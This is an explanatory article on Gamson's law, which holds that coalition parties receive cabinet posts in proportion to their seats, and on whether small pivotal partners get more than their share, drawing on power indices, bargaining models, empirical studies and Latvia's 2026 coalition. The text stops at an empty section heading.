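# Gamson's law and whether small pivotal coalition partners get more than their share

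## Cabinet posts, seats and pivotal parties

Gamson's law is the tendency of parties in a coalition government to receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute to the coalition. It is named after William Gamson, an American sociologist who published a theory of coalitions in 1961, though the version political scientists test today owes as much to two of his readers. The law fits Europe's parliamentary democracies well, but it has long puzzled theorists. Most theories of bargaining imply that a small party should get more posts than its seats alone would earn if the government needs its votes to survive. Whether such a party does get more than its share depends on what happens in coalition talks and on how "share" is defined.

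### How a coalition government forms

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, and the parliament decides who governs. A government stays in office as long as it has parliament's *confidence*, which *Government formation and removal mechanisms* (ConstitutionNet, 2017) defines as the support of a majority of members. Constitutions differ over how parliament shows this support. Some require a vote of approval, called an investiture vote, while others let a government take office unless parliament votes against it. Either way, parliament can later pass a vote of no confidence, which usually forces the government to resign or face a new election. Refusing to pass the budget may have the same effect. A party whose votes the coalition needs for its majority therefore has bargaining power over its partners for as long as the coalition lasts.

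A party that wins a majority may form a government in a day or two. Otherwise, the parties negotiate over who will join, who will hold which office and what the government will do, which can take weeks or months. The talks often end in a written coalition agreement. If they fail, the country may hold another election or get a minority government, which lacks a majority and survives because other parties tolerate it. Schleiter (2020) notes in *Government Formation and Termination* that coalitions are the usual outcome because in most democracies, most of the time, no single party controls the legislature.

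The Netherlands has an unusually explicit procedure for forming a government. According to the Dutch government's *Forming a new government*, the newly elected House debates the result within a week of taking its seats and appoints a mediator, the *informateur*, who explores which parties could govern together and helps them negotiate a programme. A *formateur* then completes the formation. The House of Representatives' *Duties of the formateur* describes this person as the likely next prime minister, who looks for ministers from the coalition parties. The same page lists the division of portfolios by the parliamentary groups' seat numbers as routine procedure, although theorists find this proportionality hard to explain.

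Political scientists usually apply the word "formateur" to the party that leads the attempt to form a government as well as to the person. In November 2026, Latvia's president asked Andris Kulbergs, the sitting prime minister, to form a government, which made his party, the United List, the formateur. Kulbergs spoke with all the potential partners before choosing the National Alliance. He then asked it to name candidates for three ministries, as Daily Baltic reported in *Kulbergs secures National Alliance support for new government* (2026). The role is not always so clear. Some countries give the outgoing government the first attempt, while in others, Schleiter points out, the formateur emerges from the bargaining itself, so leading the talks may be as much a result of a strong position as a cause of one.

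A *portfolio* is a ministerial post in the cabinet, and a party's *portfolio share* is its fraction of all the posts. In Schleiter's summary of the research, parties in coalition talks pursue office and its privileges, influence over policy, and votes at the next election. A ministry helps with all three, because it brings status and jobs, puts the party's own people in charge of a department, and gives the party something to show its supporters. Scholars dispute how much policy a minister controls. In a well-known 1990 model by Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle, each minister sets the legislative agenda in his or her own field, but later scholars rejected the idea that ministers are dictators in their fields as unrealistic.

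Posts are also useful to researchers because they are easy to count. A simple count is crude, since it gives the finance ministry the same value as the culture ministry, but it lets researchers compare hundreds of cabinets across countries and decades. No comparable record exists of the promises that party leaders exchange in private.

### Pivotal parties and the 45–45–10 legislature

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 seats, two parties have 45 seats each and a third has 10. A majority requires 51 seats, so any two of the parties can form one, but none can alone. The two large parties have 90 seats combined, and either of them has 55 with the small party.

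A party is *pivotal* in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose its majority without that party. A *minimal winning coalition* is one in which every member is pivotal. This legislature has three, one for each pair of parties. A government of all three parties would also have a majority, but none of its members would be pivotal, because any two parties have a majority without the third.

The 10-seat party can form a majority with either of the 45-seat parties but not alone. The same is true of each 45-seat party, so the three are interchangeable in making and breaking governments. Moving 35 seats from one of the large parties to the small one would not change which pairs have a majority.

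A party with 10 seats can also have no power, depending on how the other 90 seats are divided. Suppose that four parties hold 30, 30, 30 and 10 seats. Any two of the larger parties have a majority with 60 seats, while one of them together with the smallest has only 40. The 10-seat party therefore cannot bring down any winning coalition by leaving it, which makes it a *dummy party*.

A party's *seat contribution* takes no account of any of this. It is the party's seats divided by all the seats of the governing coalition:

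seat contribution = party's seats ÷ coalition's seats

A party's contribution to a government is its share of the governing parties' seats, leaving out the opposition's. The small pivotal party in the running example holds 10% of the legislature, but in a government with one of the 45-seat parties its contribution is 10 ÷ 55, or about 18%. If the dummy party joined two of the 30-seat parties in government, its contribution would be 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%. Under Gamson's law, a party's share of cabinet posts is close to its contribution, so the dummy party would get about 14% of the posts even though its partners don't need its votes, and the pivotal party would get only a little more. If posts followed bargaining power, the dummy party would get none and the pivotal party would get a large share.

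Many real governments are less simple than the running example. Schleiter reports that minimal winning coalitions account for only about a third of all cabinets. The rest include minority governments and surplus coalitions, which have more parties than a majority requires. A small partner in a surplus coalition may be unable to end the majority by leaving. If so, the argument for giving it more than its proportional share of cabinet posts no longer holds.

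### From Gamson's hypothesis to Gamson's law

Gamson himself proposed that each participant in a coalition will "expect others to demand" a share of the payoff in proportion to the resources that they contribute. This is a hypothesis about beliefs, so it leaves open whether the others make such demands or get what they ask for. Gamson also left the meaning of "resources" open, since he meant his theory to cover coalitions in general.

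This expectation affects which partners parties prefer. If all three parties in the running example hold it and care only about posts, a 45-seat party expects half of the cabinet in a coalition with the other 45-seat party, but 45 ÷ 55, or 82%, with the 10-seat party. Both large parties therefore prefer the small one as a partner. The 10-seat party expects 18% with either of them and has no reason to favour one over the other.

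Both large parties want the same small partner, and each would be better off giving it 30% or 40% of the posts than sharing the cabinet equally with its large rival. Yet Gamson's hypothesis predicts that the small party will still get only 18%. For this to hold, something must keep the small party from playing the two large parties against each other, or make the attempt fail.

Twelve years later, in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies* (1973), the political scientists Eric Browne and Mark Franklin applied Gamson's proposition about expectations to actual cabinets, using the postwar coalition governments of thirteen European countries. They defined "resources" as the parliamentary seats a party brings to the coalition and "payoff" as the ministries it receives. Both definitions are natural, but others are possible. One could also count as a resource a party's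 ability to turn the majority into a minority by leaving, in which case the 10-seat party contributes as much as its partner.

Browne and Franklin also made the proposition stricter, as they acknowledged in a note. A proportional relationship can have any ratio, such as two to one or three to one, but they tested for one to one, arguing that no other ratio fits the logic of Gamson's theory. They excluded ministers who served without a party, and two parties that had voted for a government in a crisis while refusing office, because they judged that bargaining had not produced those results. Their test therefore covers parties that wanted posts and got some, and provides little evidence about small parties that trade their votes for something else.

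They found that ministries followed seats closely, though small parties tended to receive somewhat more than their seat contribution and large parties somewhat less. This *small-party bias* was strongest in coalitions of few parties. The result turned Gamson's conjecture about politicians' expectations into a law about how cabinet posts are divided. Cabinets could be proportional because politicians expect proportional demands, as Gamson thought, or for quite different reasons, and counting ministries cannot show which explanation is correct.

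Gamson's predictions about which coalitions form fared worse. Browne had already tested them, and he and Franklin recall that the theory had about two chances in a hundred of picking the actual government out of all the possible winning coalitions. The rule for dividing posts has outlasted the account of coalition-building around it, in which every party seeks the smallest possible majority.

### What counts as more than a fair share

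Suppose the 10-seat party forms a government with one of the 45-seat parties, and their cabinet has twelve posts of equal value. "More than its share" can mean at least three things.

| Baseline | How to work it out | Share | Posts out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat contribution | 10 of the coalition's 55 seats | 18% | 2.2 |
| Share of bargaining power | one of three interchangeable parties | 33% | 4 |
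| Equal split | one of two partners, each able to end the government | 50% | 6 |

If the small party gets three posts, it has 25% of the cabinet. That is well above its share of the coalition's seats, below its share of bargaining power, and half of what an equal split would give it. Writers who disagree about whether small parties get too many posts or too few may therefore be describing the same cabinet. The small-party bias is measured relative to seats, so a party can benefit from it and still receive much less than its pivotal position would suggest.

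The figure of one third follows from the fact that the three parties are interchangeable. Any measure based only on which coalitions win must score them equally, as the power indices do. But one third is a share of the power in the whole legislature, including the party that ends up in opposition, so it fits the small party's prospects before anyone knows who will govern. If each of the three pairs is equally likely to form and partners always split the posts equally, the small party is in government two times out of three and holds half the cabinet each time, for an average of one third. Once it is in office and one large party is shut out, the same reasoning gives it one half, so one third is the more cautious benchmark for a party already in government.

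Ministries also come in whole numbers, so the 10-seat party cannot have 2.2 posts out of twelve. With two it falls slightly short of its seat contribution, and with three it gets seven percentage points more. A single post is a large part of a small party's total, so a premium in one cabinet can result entirely from rounding.

The Latvian government of November 2026 comes close to the running example and has all of these complications. Daily Baltic's *Expert says smaller partners could hold decisive sway in coalition* (2026) reports that the United List had 41 seats and the National Alliance 10, a bare majority of 51 in a parliament of 100. The National Alliance therefore contributed just under 20% of the coalition's seats. According to Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs presents proposed cabinet and government declaration* (2026), it was to lead the ministries of interior, culture and welfare, while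 the United List chose the candidates for the other posts. Daily Baltic's *Latvian parliament to vote on Kulberg’s second government* (2026) lists a prime minister and thirteen ministers, leaving aside a climate and energy ministry due for closure. The National Alliance's three posts were 21% of these fourteen. An equal split would have given it seven posts and exact proportionality 2.7, so it received the whole number nearest its proportional share.

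The National Alliance's share depends on how one counts the five ministries that were to go to people without a party. If one leaves them out, and if none of them were among the National Alliance's three, its share rises by twelve percentage points to three posts out of nine, or a third. Counting them on the United List's side seems more sensible, since that party chose the candidates for every post outside the National Alliance's three.

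The National Alliance was also in a weaker position than the 10-seat party of the example, because it had no second large party to turn to. Without the United List, it could have reached a majority only by bringing together nearly everyone else in parliament. The United List did have another possible partner, Latvia First, whose 17 seats would have given it 58. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *В Латвии утвердили новое правительство во главе с проукраинским премьер-министром Кулбергсом* (2026) that parliament approved the new government by 57 votes to 34. That was at least six more votes than the two partners had between them, so the government also drew support from outside its own ranks. A pivotal party can still have little bargaining power if its partner can replace it more easily than it can replace its partner.

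Sanda Liepiņa, director of the Latvian think tank Providus, nevertheless thought that the narrow majority gave the smaller partners decisive influence over final decisions, and expected the same when the state budget came up. If she is right, the National Alliance may get part of its reward for joining the coalition through spending and legislation, which a count of ministries would not include.

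## What bargaining theory predicts for a small pivotal party

Most theories of coalition bargaining predict that the 10-seat party in the running example will average about a third of the cabinet posts, counting the times when it ends up in opposition. Its predicted share when it is in government is a third, a half or two thirds, depending on how the parties make offers. All these figures are well above its seat contribution of 18%. But one of these theories predicts a share below 18% if the party rarely leads the talks and the parties lose from delay.

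In the calculations below, A and B are the two 45-seat parties and C is the 10-seat party.

### Power indices and voting weights

A power index scores a party by how often it is pivotal. If parties join a coalition one at a time, a party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival creates the majority. Three parties can join in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The second party to join always creates the majority, since no party has 51 seats alone but any two together do. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

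The Banzhaf index leaves out the order of arrival. *Neural Payoff Machines* (Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the proportion of all possible groups of other parties that a party would turn from losing to winning by joining them. C can face four such groups: nobody, A alone, B alone, or A and B together. It creates a majority by joining A alone or B alone. It has no majority by itself, and A and B together already have one, so C scores two out of four, or one half. A and B also score one half, and dividing each score by the sum of all three gives one third each.

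Koki and Leonardos (2018), in *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012*, interpret the Shapley-Shubik index as the share of a prize that a party can expect from entering a winning coalition. They found that in the Greek parliament elected in June 2012, the left-wing party SYRIZA had nearly 24% of the seats but an index of 12%. The centre-left PASOK had the same index, although its share of the vote was 14 percentage points smaller.

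Voting weights also show which parties are interchangeable. In the running example the weights are (1,1,1), and any two parties make a majority. *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with a dummy party, whose weight is zero. Four parties hold 6, 5, 5 and 1 of the 17 seats, and a majority is 9. Any two of the larger parties reach 9 without the single-seat party, so the weights are (1,1,1,0).

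A small change in seats can reverse this. If the largest party won one seat from each of the 5-seat parties, the four parties would hold 8, 4, 4 and 1 seats. The largest party could then reach 9 with any one partner, while the other three could reach 9 without it only by joining together. The weights become (2,1,1,1), so the single-seat party now has as much weight as a party with 4 seats.

Ansolabehere and colleagues calculated the weights for 240 parliaments in which no party had a majority, covering fourteen countries from 1946 to 2001. Some dummy parties had as much as 10% of the seats. The most common pattern, found in 36 parliaments, was three parties of equal weight, sometimes alongside dummy parties, so the running example resembles real parliaments.

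### How competition sets the price of a partner

Power indices treat all orders or groups of parties as equally likely, but a party forming a government has reason to look for partners that ask for few posts relative to their voting weight. *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) starts from this difference. Suppose a party with a voting weight of 1 will join a government for two posts, while a party with a weight of 2 wants five. A formateur that needs two more units of weight can get them for four posts by inviting two parties of weight 1, so nobody invites the party that wants five unless it asks for less. If it asked for only three, every formateur would want it, and it could ask for more. Competition pushes its demand towards four posts, which is the same number per unit of weight as the smaller parties ask for.

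In the running example, A needs one more unit of weight, and B and C have one unit each. B's extra 35 seats don't help A, so B can't demand a larger share because of them. If C accepted a smaller share than B, both large parties would always choose C as their partner, and C could then ask for more.

A party's expected share of posts can differ from its power index, even though both depend only on which coalitions win. Suppose one party has 40 seats and four others have 15 each. The large party needs only one partner, while the small parties can govern without it only if all four unite, so the weights are (3,1,1,1,1). A 15-seat party has a Shapley-Shubik index of 10% and a Banzhaf index of 9%. In the model of Snyder and colleagues, it expects more than either index suggests, 14% of the posts, because it holds one seventh of the total weight.

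Ansolabehere and colleagues turned the argument about prices into an equation. Let W be the total weight of all the parties in the legislature, let w be the weight of one party, and count the whole cabinet as 1. The price of weight is c, on a scale where c = 1 means that a partner's share of the posts equals its share of the legislature's total weight:

partner's share = c × w ÷ W

If W is odd, the smallest possible majority has (W + 1) ÷ 2 units of weight. The formateur supplies its own w units and buys the others from its partners at c ÷ W each. It keeps whatever is left of the cabinet:

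formateur's share = 1 − c × (W + 1) ÷ 2W + c × w ÷ W

The middle term is the share the formateur would have to give up in exchange for a whole majority's votes, and the last term is the part it doesn't have to give up because it has votes of its own. The derivation assumes that all minimal winning coalitions have the same total weight, as they do in the running example.

With W = 3 and w = 1, the partner gets c/3 and the formateur gets 1 − c/3, however many seats each holds. The theories then differ only in the value they give c. Ansolabehere and colleagues consider a value above 2 implausible, because parties would then rather be partners than lead a government. Impatience and risk aversion tend to lower c, because they make partners more willing to settle. Supermajority rules may raise it.

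### One offer at a time: the Baron-Ferejohn model

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the most widely used model of legislative bargaining in 1989. *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining*, a review of the field by Eraslan and Evdokimov (2019), begins with it. In the model, a party picked by lottery proposes how to divide a prize. If a majority votes for the proposal, the game ends. If not, another lottery picks a proposer, perhaps the same one, and the process repeats. In the standard version, nobody can amend a proposal. In coalition talks, the prize is the cabinet and the proposer is the formateur.

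Suppose that A, B and C have equal chances of proposing and that delay costs them nothing. They are then in the same position at the start of every round, so each expects the same share, v. A party will accept v, since that is what it can expect if the talks go on. The proposer needs only one partner. It offers v to one of the other parties and nothing to the other, and keeps 1 − v. Each party has one chance in three of being the proposer and one in three of being the partner, so

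v = 1/3 × (1 − v) + 1/3 × v = 1/3

The partner gets a third of the posts and the proposer two thirds, which corresponds to c = 1.

C would accept half as much as A even though its votes are just as necessary to the government. If C refuses, it has one chance in three of proposing next and getting two thirds, one chance in three of being offered one third again, and one chance in three of getting nothing because A and B govern together. These outcomes average one third, so C gains nothing by refusing. A can offer so little because it can replace C with B.

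This solution assumes that each party's strategy is the same in every round, so a party cannot, for instance, punish a greedy formateur in later rounds. Without this restriction the game has many equilibria, or sets of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Montero and Vidal-Puga (2007), in *Demand Commitment in Legislative Bargaining*, list this among the model's possible drawbacks, along with the proposer's large advantage.

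The ban on amendments also matters. Ansolabehere and colleagues expect c to be above 1 if legislators can amend proposals, because the proposer must then offer more to secure support. But Britz and Gersbach (2026) find in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* that when amendments are allowed, delays tend to be longer and divisions less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. The right to amend may therefore protect a small partner less than the earlier analysis suggested.

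### Competing demands: Morelli's model

Ten years after Baron and Ferejohn, Morelli's *Demand Competition and Policy Compromise in Legislative Bargaining* replaced complete proposals with demands. The parties take turns stating the share they each want. Once a party can form a majority with parties that have already spoken, it may close a deal with them and take what is left after their demands.

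Suppose A speaks first and demands 60% of the posts. B could join A for the remaining 40%, but it can do better by demanding 59%. C, speaking last, would then rather take 41% with B than 40% with A, and A would end up in opposition. If A demands 50%, B can join A for the other 50% and would get less by undercutting A. A gains nothing by demanding less than half, so it demands exactly half and B accepts.

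The argument is the same whichever party speaks first. In Morelli's *Party Formation and Policy Outcomes Under Different Electoral Systems*, when none of three parties has a majority alone, the two that govern together share the posts equally. C would therefore get half the cabinet in a government with A or B. A partner's share in this legislature is c/3, so c must be 1.5. The general formula is c = 2W ÷ (W + 1), which approaches 2 as the total weight W grows.

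Ansolabehere and colleagues call this prediction Gamson's law because every governing party, including the formateur, gets posts in proportion to what it contributes. But they measure contributions in voting weight, while researchers have usually tested Gamson's law using seats. C supplies half of a two-party government's voting weight but only 18% of its seats, so the two versions predict very different shares of posts for C.

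In Morelli's model, parties demand a policy as well as posts. If they care about posts first and policy second, they adopt the middle party's policy, regardless of the order in which they make their demands. If C stood politically between A and B, it would get half the posts whenever it governed, and its preferred policy whether or not it governed.

The two models differ in how many offers can compete at once. A Baron-Ferejohn proposer makes the only offer, and a partner that rejects it must wait for the next round with no guarantee of a better one. In Morelli's model, a party that asks for too much immediately faces a rival demand. Real coalition talks can resemble either. A formateur who speaks to every potential partner and then chooses one, as Latvia's Kulbergs did, is closer to a Baron-Ferejohn proposer. Small parties that negotiate with two large rivals at the same time may do better.

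### Averages and actual cabinets

Before anyone knows who will lead the talks, both models give C an expected share of one third, as do the power indices. The models differ in what they predict once the leader is known. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) sets out these predictions side by side. The table applies them to the running example, with a cabinet of twelve equal posts.

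| Theory | C's average share before the talks | C's share as partner | C's share as formateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson's law, using seats | 18% | 18% (2.2 posts) | 18% (2.2 posts) |
| Baron-Ferejohn, equal chances, no cost of delay | 33% | 33% (4 posts) | 67% (8 posts) |
| Demand bargaining | 33% | 50% (6 posts) | 50% (6 posts) |

Since both large parties prefer C as a partner under Gamson's law, C would always be in government, and its average share would equal its share when in government. A and B would each govern half the time and average 41%. In the bargaining models, C gets a larger share when it is in government, but it may spend some time in opposition.

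For studying cabinets, the relevant figures are those for parties already in government, because a cabinet is a single deal between particular parties and its formateur is usually known. Ansolabehere and colleagues point out that a researcher who adds up many separate spending decisions can compare the totals with power indices or expected payoffs.

### Small parties in larger legislatures

Voting weight predicts a party's expected payoff less reliably when there are more than three parties. Montero's *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting* works out when the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts expected payoffs proportional to weight, assuming that each party's chance of proposing is also proportional to its weight. She applied the condition to the coalition governments of fourteen countries from 1946 to 2001. It held in about 69% of the legislatures, ranging from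 28% in Italy to 100% in Australia and Austria.

One of her examples corresponds to a legislature with 35, 25, 25 and 15 seats. The largest party has a majority with either of the 25-seat parties, but only 50 seats with the smallest. The 15-seat party is pivotal in just one minimal winning coalition, with both 25-seat parties. The weights are (3,2,2,1), so the smallest party has one eighth of the total weight, or 12.5%, but its expected payoff is one fourteenth, about 7%. The 25-seat parties expect four fourteenths each, more than their share of the weight, because both the largest and the smallest party need them. The argument about substitutes does not hold here because there is only one 15-seat party, so no formateur can replace a 25-seat party with two 15-seat parties.

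Small parties can fare even worse in demand bargaining. Montero and Vidal-Puga found a counterexample to Morelli's claim that the governing parties always share posts in proportion to weight. In their game, each party makes one demand and the leading party decides who speaks when. The parties have weights (3,2,2,1,1), corresponding to seats of 34, 22, 22, 11 and 11. The 34-seat party speaks first and demands the whole cabinet, then lets the two 11-seat parties speak next and the 22-seat parties last.

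An 11-seat party could try to form a majority with the two 22-seat parties instead, but those two need only one small partner and would take whichever asked for less. Each 11-seat party knows that the other can undercut it, so both may as well join the 34-seat party without getting any posts. Both are pivotal in that government, which has 56 seats and would lose its majority if either left. This can't happen in the running example, where Morelli's equal split still holds because all three parties have the same weight.

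### When the small party rarely leads

In the Baron-Ferejohn calculation, C was as likely to propose as A or B, which is unrealistic. Among the 36 governments that Ansolabehere and colleagues studied in legislatures with three parties of equal weight, the largest party led 26 and the second largest led nine. The smallest, which had 12% of the seats on average, led only one.

As long as delay costs nothing, rarely proposing does not lower C's expected share. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, proved that each of three such parties still expects one third if all of them have some chance of proposing. Suppose that C proposes 10% of the time and A and B propose 45% of the time each. If everyone expects one third, a partner costs one third and the proposer keeps two thirds. A doesn't care whether it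 pays B or C, so the model leaves room for it to invite one more often than the other. Let q be the probability that a large party invites C when it proposes. C's expected share is then

1/3 = 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × q × 1/3

Multiplying by 3 gives 1 = 0.2 + 0.9q, so q = 8/9. C leads 10% of the governments and is the partner in another 80%. The frequent invitations make up for C's few chances to lead. If A and B invited C less often, C would expect less than a third and settle for less, so both would then prefer it as a partner. Frechette and colleagues applied the same logic to parties with votes of 45, 45 and 9 and chances of proposing in the same proportions. They calculated that the large parties would invite the small one 90% of the time.

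The outcome can change when parties value a share of the cabinet less if they get it later. The *discount factor* is the fraction of its value that a share keeps when it comes one round later. If it is 0.9, a party will accept 0.9 times what it expects from the next round. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and C proposes 3% of the time, as the smallest parties did in the sample. Let s be C's expected share and L be each large party's expected share. The three shares add up to 1, so L = (1 − s) ÷ 2.

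C now expects less than A or B, which makes it the cheaper partner, so the large parties always invite it. Montero's version of the model allows for any chances of proposing and any discount factor. In this case, her equation for a party's expected payoff becomes

s = 0.03 × (1 − 0.9L) + 0.97 × 0.9s

The first term covers the times when C proposes and pays a large party 0.9L. The second covers the times when A or B proposes and pays C 0.9s. Replacing L with (1 − s) ÷ 2 gives

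s = 0.03 × (0.55 + 0.45s) + 0.873s

0.1135s = 0.0165

s ≈ 0.145

As a partner, C gets 0.9 × 0.145, or about 13% of the posts. A large formateur would have to give the other large party about 38% of the cabinet, so it has no reason to pass over C. C is in every government, and every government depends on its votes, but as a partner it gets only 1.6 of the twelve posts, fewer than the 2.2 it would get in proportion to its seats.

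C can't use its popularity as a partner to get more posts because A and B never bid for it at the same time. If it refuses A's low offer, it will probably get another low offer in the next round, from A or B, and it will have lost time. It can ask for more only to the extent that it might lead the next attempt itself. If it had no chance of proposing, any loss from delay would reduce its expected share to zero, even though the only possible government without it would be A and B together.

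| C's chance of proposing | Discount factor | How often A or B invites C | C's expected share | C's share as partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 89% | 33% | 33% |
| 3% | 1 | 97% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 98% | 33% | 30% |
| 3% | 0.99 | 98% | 33% | 33% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 100% | 15% | 13% |

In the table, C's expected share drops only when C rarely proposes and delay reduces the value of a deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, C still expects a third if it proposes at least one time in twelve. Its share as a partner falls below its seat contribution when it proposes less than about 4.4% of the time. Frechette and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a party's expected share is one third whatever the discount factor. That is true in their experiment with discounting, where each party was equally likely to propose, but not for a party that proposes as rarely as the smallest parties in the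 European sample.

Both assumptions behind the low figure are debatable. One government out of 36 is weak evidence for a probability of 3%. That count also covers only successful attempts to form a government, whereas C's bargaining power depends on whether it could have led one if the talks had failed. A discount factor of 0.9 means that each failed round reduces the cabinet's value by a tenth. If the only loss were time in office, this would be almost five months of a four-year term. Two weeks of extra talks would reduce the value by about 1%, and C would then still get about a third. The low figure is more plausible where a failed attempt could lead to a new election that C fears, or where the public would blame C for the delay.

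Snyder and colleagues show that the chance of leading can also favour small parties. If all parties propose equally often, those with the least voting weight may expect a larger share of the prize than their share of the weight. They apply this to the original Council of Ministers of the European Community, where member governments had different numbers of votes. Luxembourg had one vote out of 17 and was never pivotal, so it scores zero on power indices. With one chance in six of proposing, it expects about 5% of the prize, all of it from the times when it proposes.

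Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proved that any division of expected payoffs among the players can be an equilibrium of this kind of bargaining under some assignment of proposal rights. This holds for any discount factor and any voting rule under which adding supporters to a winning coalition can't make it lose. A theorist therefore can't predict C's expected share from the fact that it is pivotal without also knowing how often it could propose. The fixed one-third share in the three-party game without discounting is compatible with this result, because other divisions there require that at least one party never proposes.

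It also matters whether the parties know who will propose next. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that the first proposer takes everything if the others can rule out enough of the possible proposers for the following round. Suppose that by custom the largest party, A, tries to form a government first and the second largest, B, tries next. If A fails, B will propose next and offer C as little as it can, so C has nothing better to wait for. In this model, A can form a government with C without giving it any posts.

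## How closely cabinet posts follow seats

In real cabinets, a party that brings 10 of a coalition's 55 seats gets between 20% and 26% of the posts on average, depending on the estimate. That is more than the 18% of seats it contributes, but less than the third or half of posts that most bargaining models predict for such a partner. The estimates differ because some researchers weight posts by importance, and because ordinary regression is poorly suited to shares of a fixed total.

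### Testing for strict proportionality

In *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, Browne and Franklin found a correlation of 0.926 between parties' shares of their coalition's seats and their shares of its ministries. A correlation of 1 would mean that, on a graph of ministry share against seat share, every party lay exactly on a rising straight line. Squaring 0.926 gives 0.86, so differences in seat share account for 86% of the variation in ministry share.

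But a high correlation does not prove that posts are proportional to seats. Suppose that each party in a two-party government got a quarter of the cabinet automatically, plus half of its seat contribution. The correlation would be a perfect 1, yet C would get 34% of the posts for 18% of the seats. To test proportionality, researchers have to find out which line the parties lie on. They usually do so with a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data:

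portfolio share = a + b × seat contribution

The intercept, a, is the cabinet share that the line predicts for a party with almost no seats. The slope, b, is how many percentage points a party's cabinet share rises with each extra percentage point of the coalition's seats. Browne and Franklin's one-to-one hypothesis requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the intercept is above 0 and the slope is below 1, small parties get more than their proportional share of posts and large parties get less.

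Paul Warwick and James Druckman (2006), in *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox*, fitted such a line to 807 parties in 268 governments from fourteen Western European countries. They found an intercept of 0.069 and a slope of 0.793. For C in a government with A, this gives

0.069 + 0.793 × 10/55 = 0.213

or 21.3% of the posts. In a cabinet of twelve that is an average of 2.6 posts, as if parties like C got three posts slightly more than half the time and two posts otherwise.

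Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, got almost the same line when they applied the usual method to 308 governments in sixteen parliamentary democracies, with an intercept near 0.07 and a slope close to 0.80. Seats accounted for about 90% of the variation in posts. Small parties can still do well despite this close fit, because an extra three percentage points hardly matter to a party with most of the cabinet but increase C's share by a sixth.

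These lines don't separate pivotal parties from others. The 21.3% is an average for all parties with 18% of a coalition's seats, including those their partners didn't need for a majority. Warwick and Druckman also ran tests with voting weights, which bear more directly on bargaining power.

### Weighting posts by importance

A small party might get extra posts because those posts are minor. To check this, Warwick and Druckman used a survey in which experts on each country rated the importance of its cabinet posts relative to an ordinary post. An ordinary post counted as 1, so a post twice as important counted as 2. Under this method, called *salience weighting*, a party's weighted share is the total rating of its posts divided by the total rating of the whole cabinet.

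Suppose a cabinet of twelve has a prime minister rated 2, a finance minister rated 1.5 and ten other ministers rated 0.85 each. The ratings add up to 12. If C gets three of the ten lesser posts, it has 25% of the posts but 2.55 ÷ 12, or 21%, of their value. If it gets the finance ministry and one lesser post instead, it has 17% of the posts but almost 20% of the value. A simple count of posts can therefore make a small party's share look too large or too small.

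With weighted posts, Warwick and Druckman's intercept fell to 0.052 and the slope rose to 0.843, so both moved closer to strict proportionality. C's share becomes

0.052 + 0.843 × 10/55 = 0.205

or 20.5% of the cabinet's value. Its premium over its seat contribution shrinks from 3.1 percentage points to 2.3. Small parties do tend to get less important posts, but this explains only about a quarter of the bias in the simple count.

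Parties that lead governments, called formateurs, brought 58.5% of their coalitions' seats on average but got 55.3% of the cabinet's weighted value, even though they usually hold the prime minister's post. The weighted line gives 54.5% to any party with that share of seats, so formateurs got about what their size alone would predict. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, a formateur in the running example would get two thirds.

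A single expert rating cannot reflect changes in a ministry's importance from one government to the next. To try to avoid this problem, Bucur, in *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries*, used the decrees that appoint French governments. These list members in order of rank, and Bucur turned each minister's place on the list into a score. With these scores, parties' shares of posts matched their shares of seats almost one to one in French cabinets from 1959 to 2014, and the small-party bias nearly disappeared.

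Bucur gives the example of the French Greens, who joined a Socialist-led government in May 2012. They brought 2% of the seats, enough for one post, but got two of the 35, ranked seventh and 31st. If the top post scores 35 points and each later one scores a point less, the seventh post is worth 4.6% of the cabinet's total and the 31st is worth 0.8%. On this scale, the seventh post alone would give the Greens more than twice their proportional share.

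Bucur acknowledges that official rankings are also flawed, because they come out of the same negotiations as the posts. A ministry may rank highly because an important politician holds it. The French result is also limited to one country with a powerful president, whereas Warwick and Druckman found a smaller but persistent bias across fourteen countries.

### The effect of indivisible posts

Part of the small-party bias arises because a party cannot hold a fraction of a post. A party that contributes 2% of a coalition's seats has a proportional share of 0.3 posts in a fifteen-post cabinet. If it gets none, researchers normally don't count it as a governing party. If it gets one, it holds 6.7% of the cabinet, more than three times its share of the seats. The smallest parties in the data can therefore get more than their proportional share, but hardly ever less.

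Rounding can give a larger party either more or less than its proportional share of posts. If cabinets always rounded to the nearest whole number, these gains and losses would roughly cancel out across many governments. C would get two of the twelve posts, slightly less than its share of the coalition's seats, so rounding alone can't explain why parties of its size get more.

The minimum number of posts for the smallest parties can still affect the estimate for parties like C, even though it doesn't apply to them. The smallest parties pull up the left end of the regression line, which raises the intercept and flattens the slope. Because the line is straight, it also predicts more posts for parties like C.

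An earlier study by Indridason, cited in Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason's *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law* (2013), found that neither indivisible posts nor a minimum number of posts that parties will accept could fully explain the small-party advantage. The advantage appeared in every country in the sample, so it was not due to a few unusual countries.

### Why ordinary regression misleads

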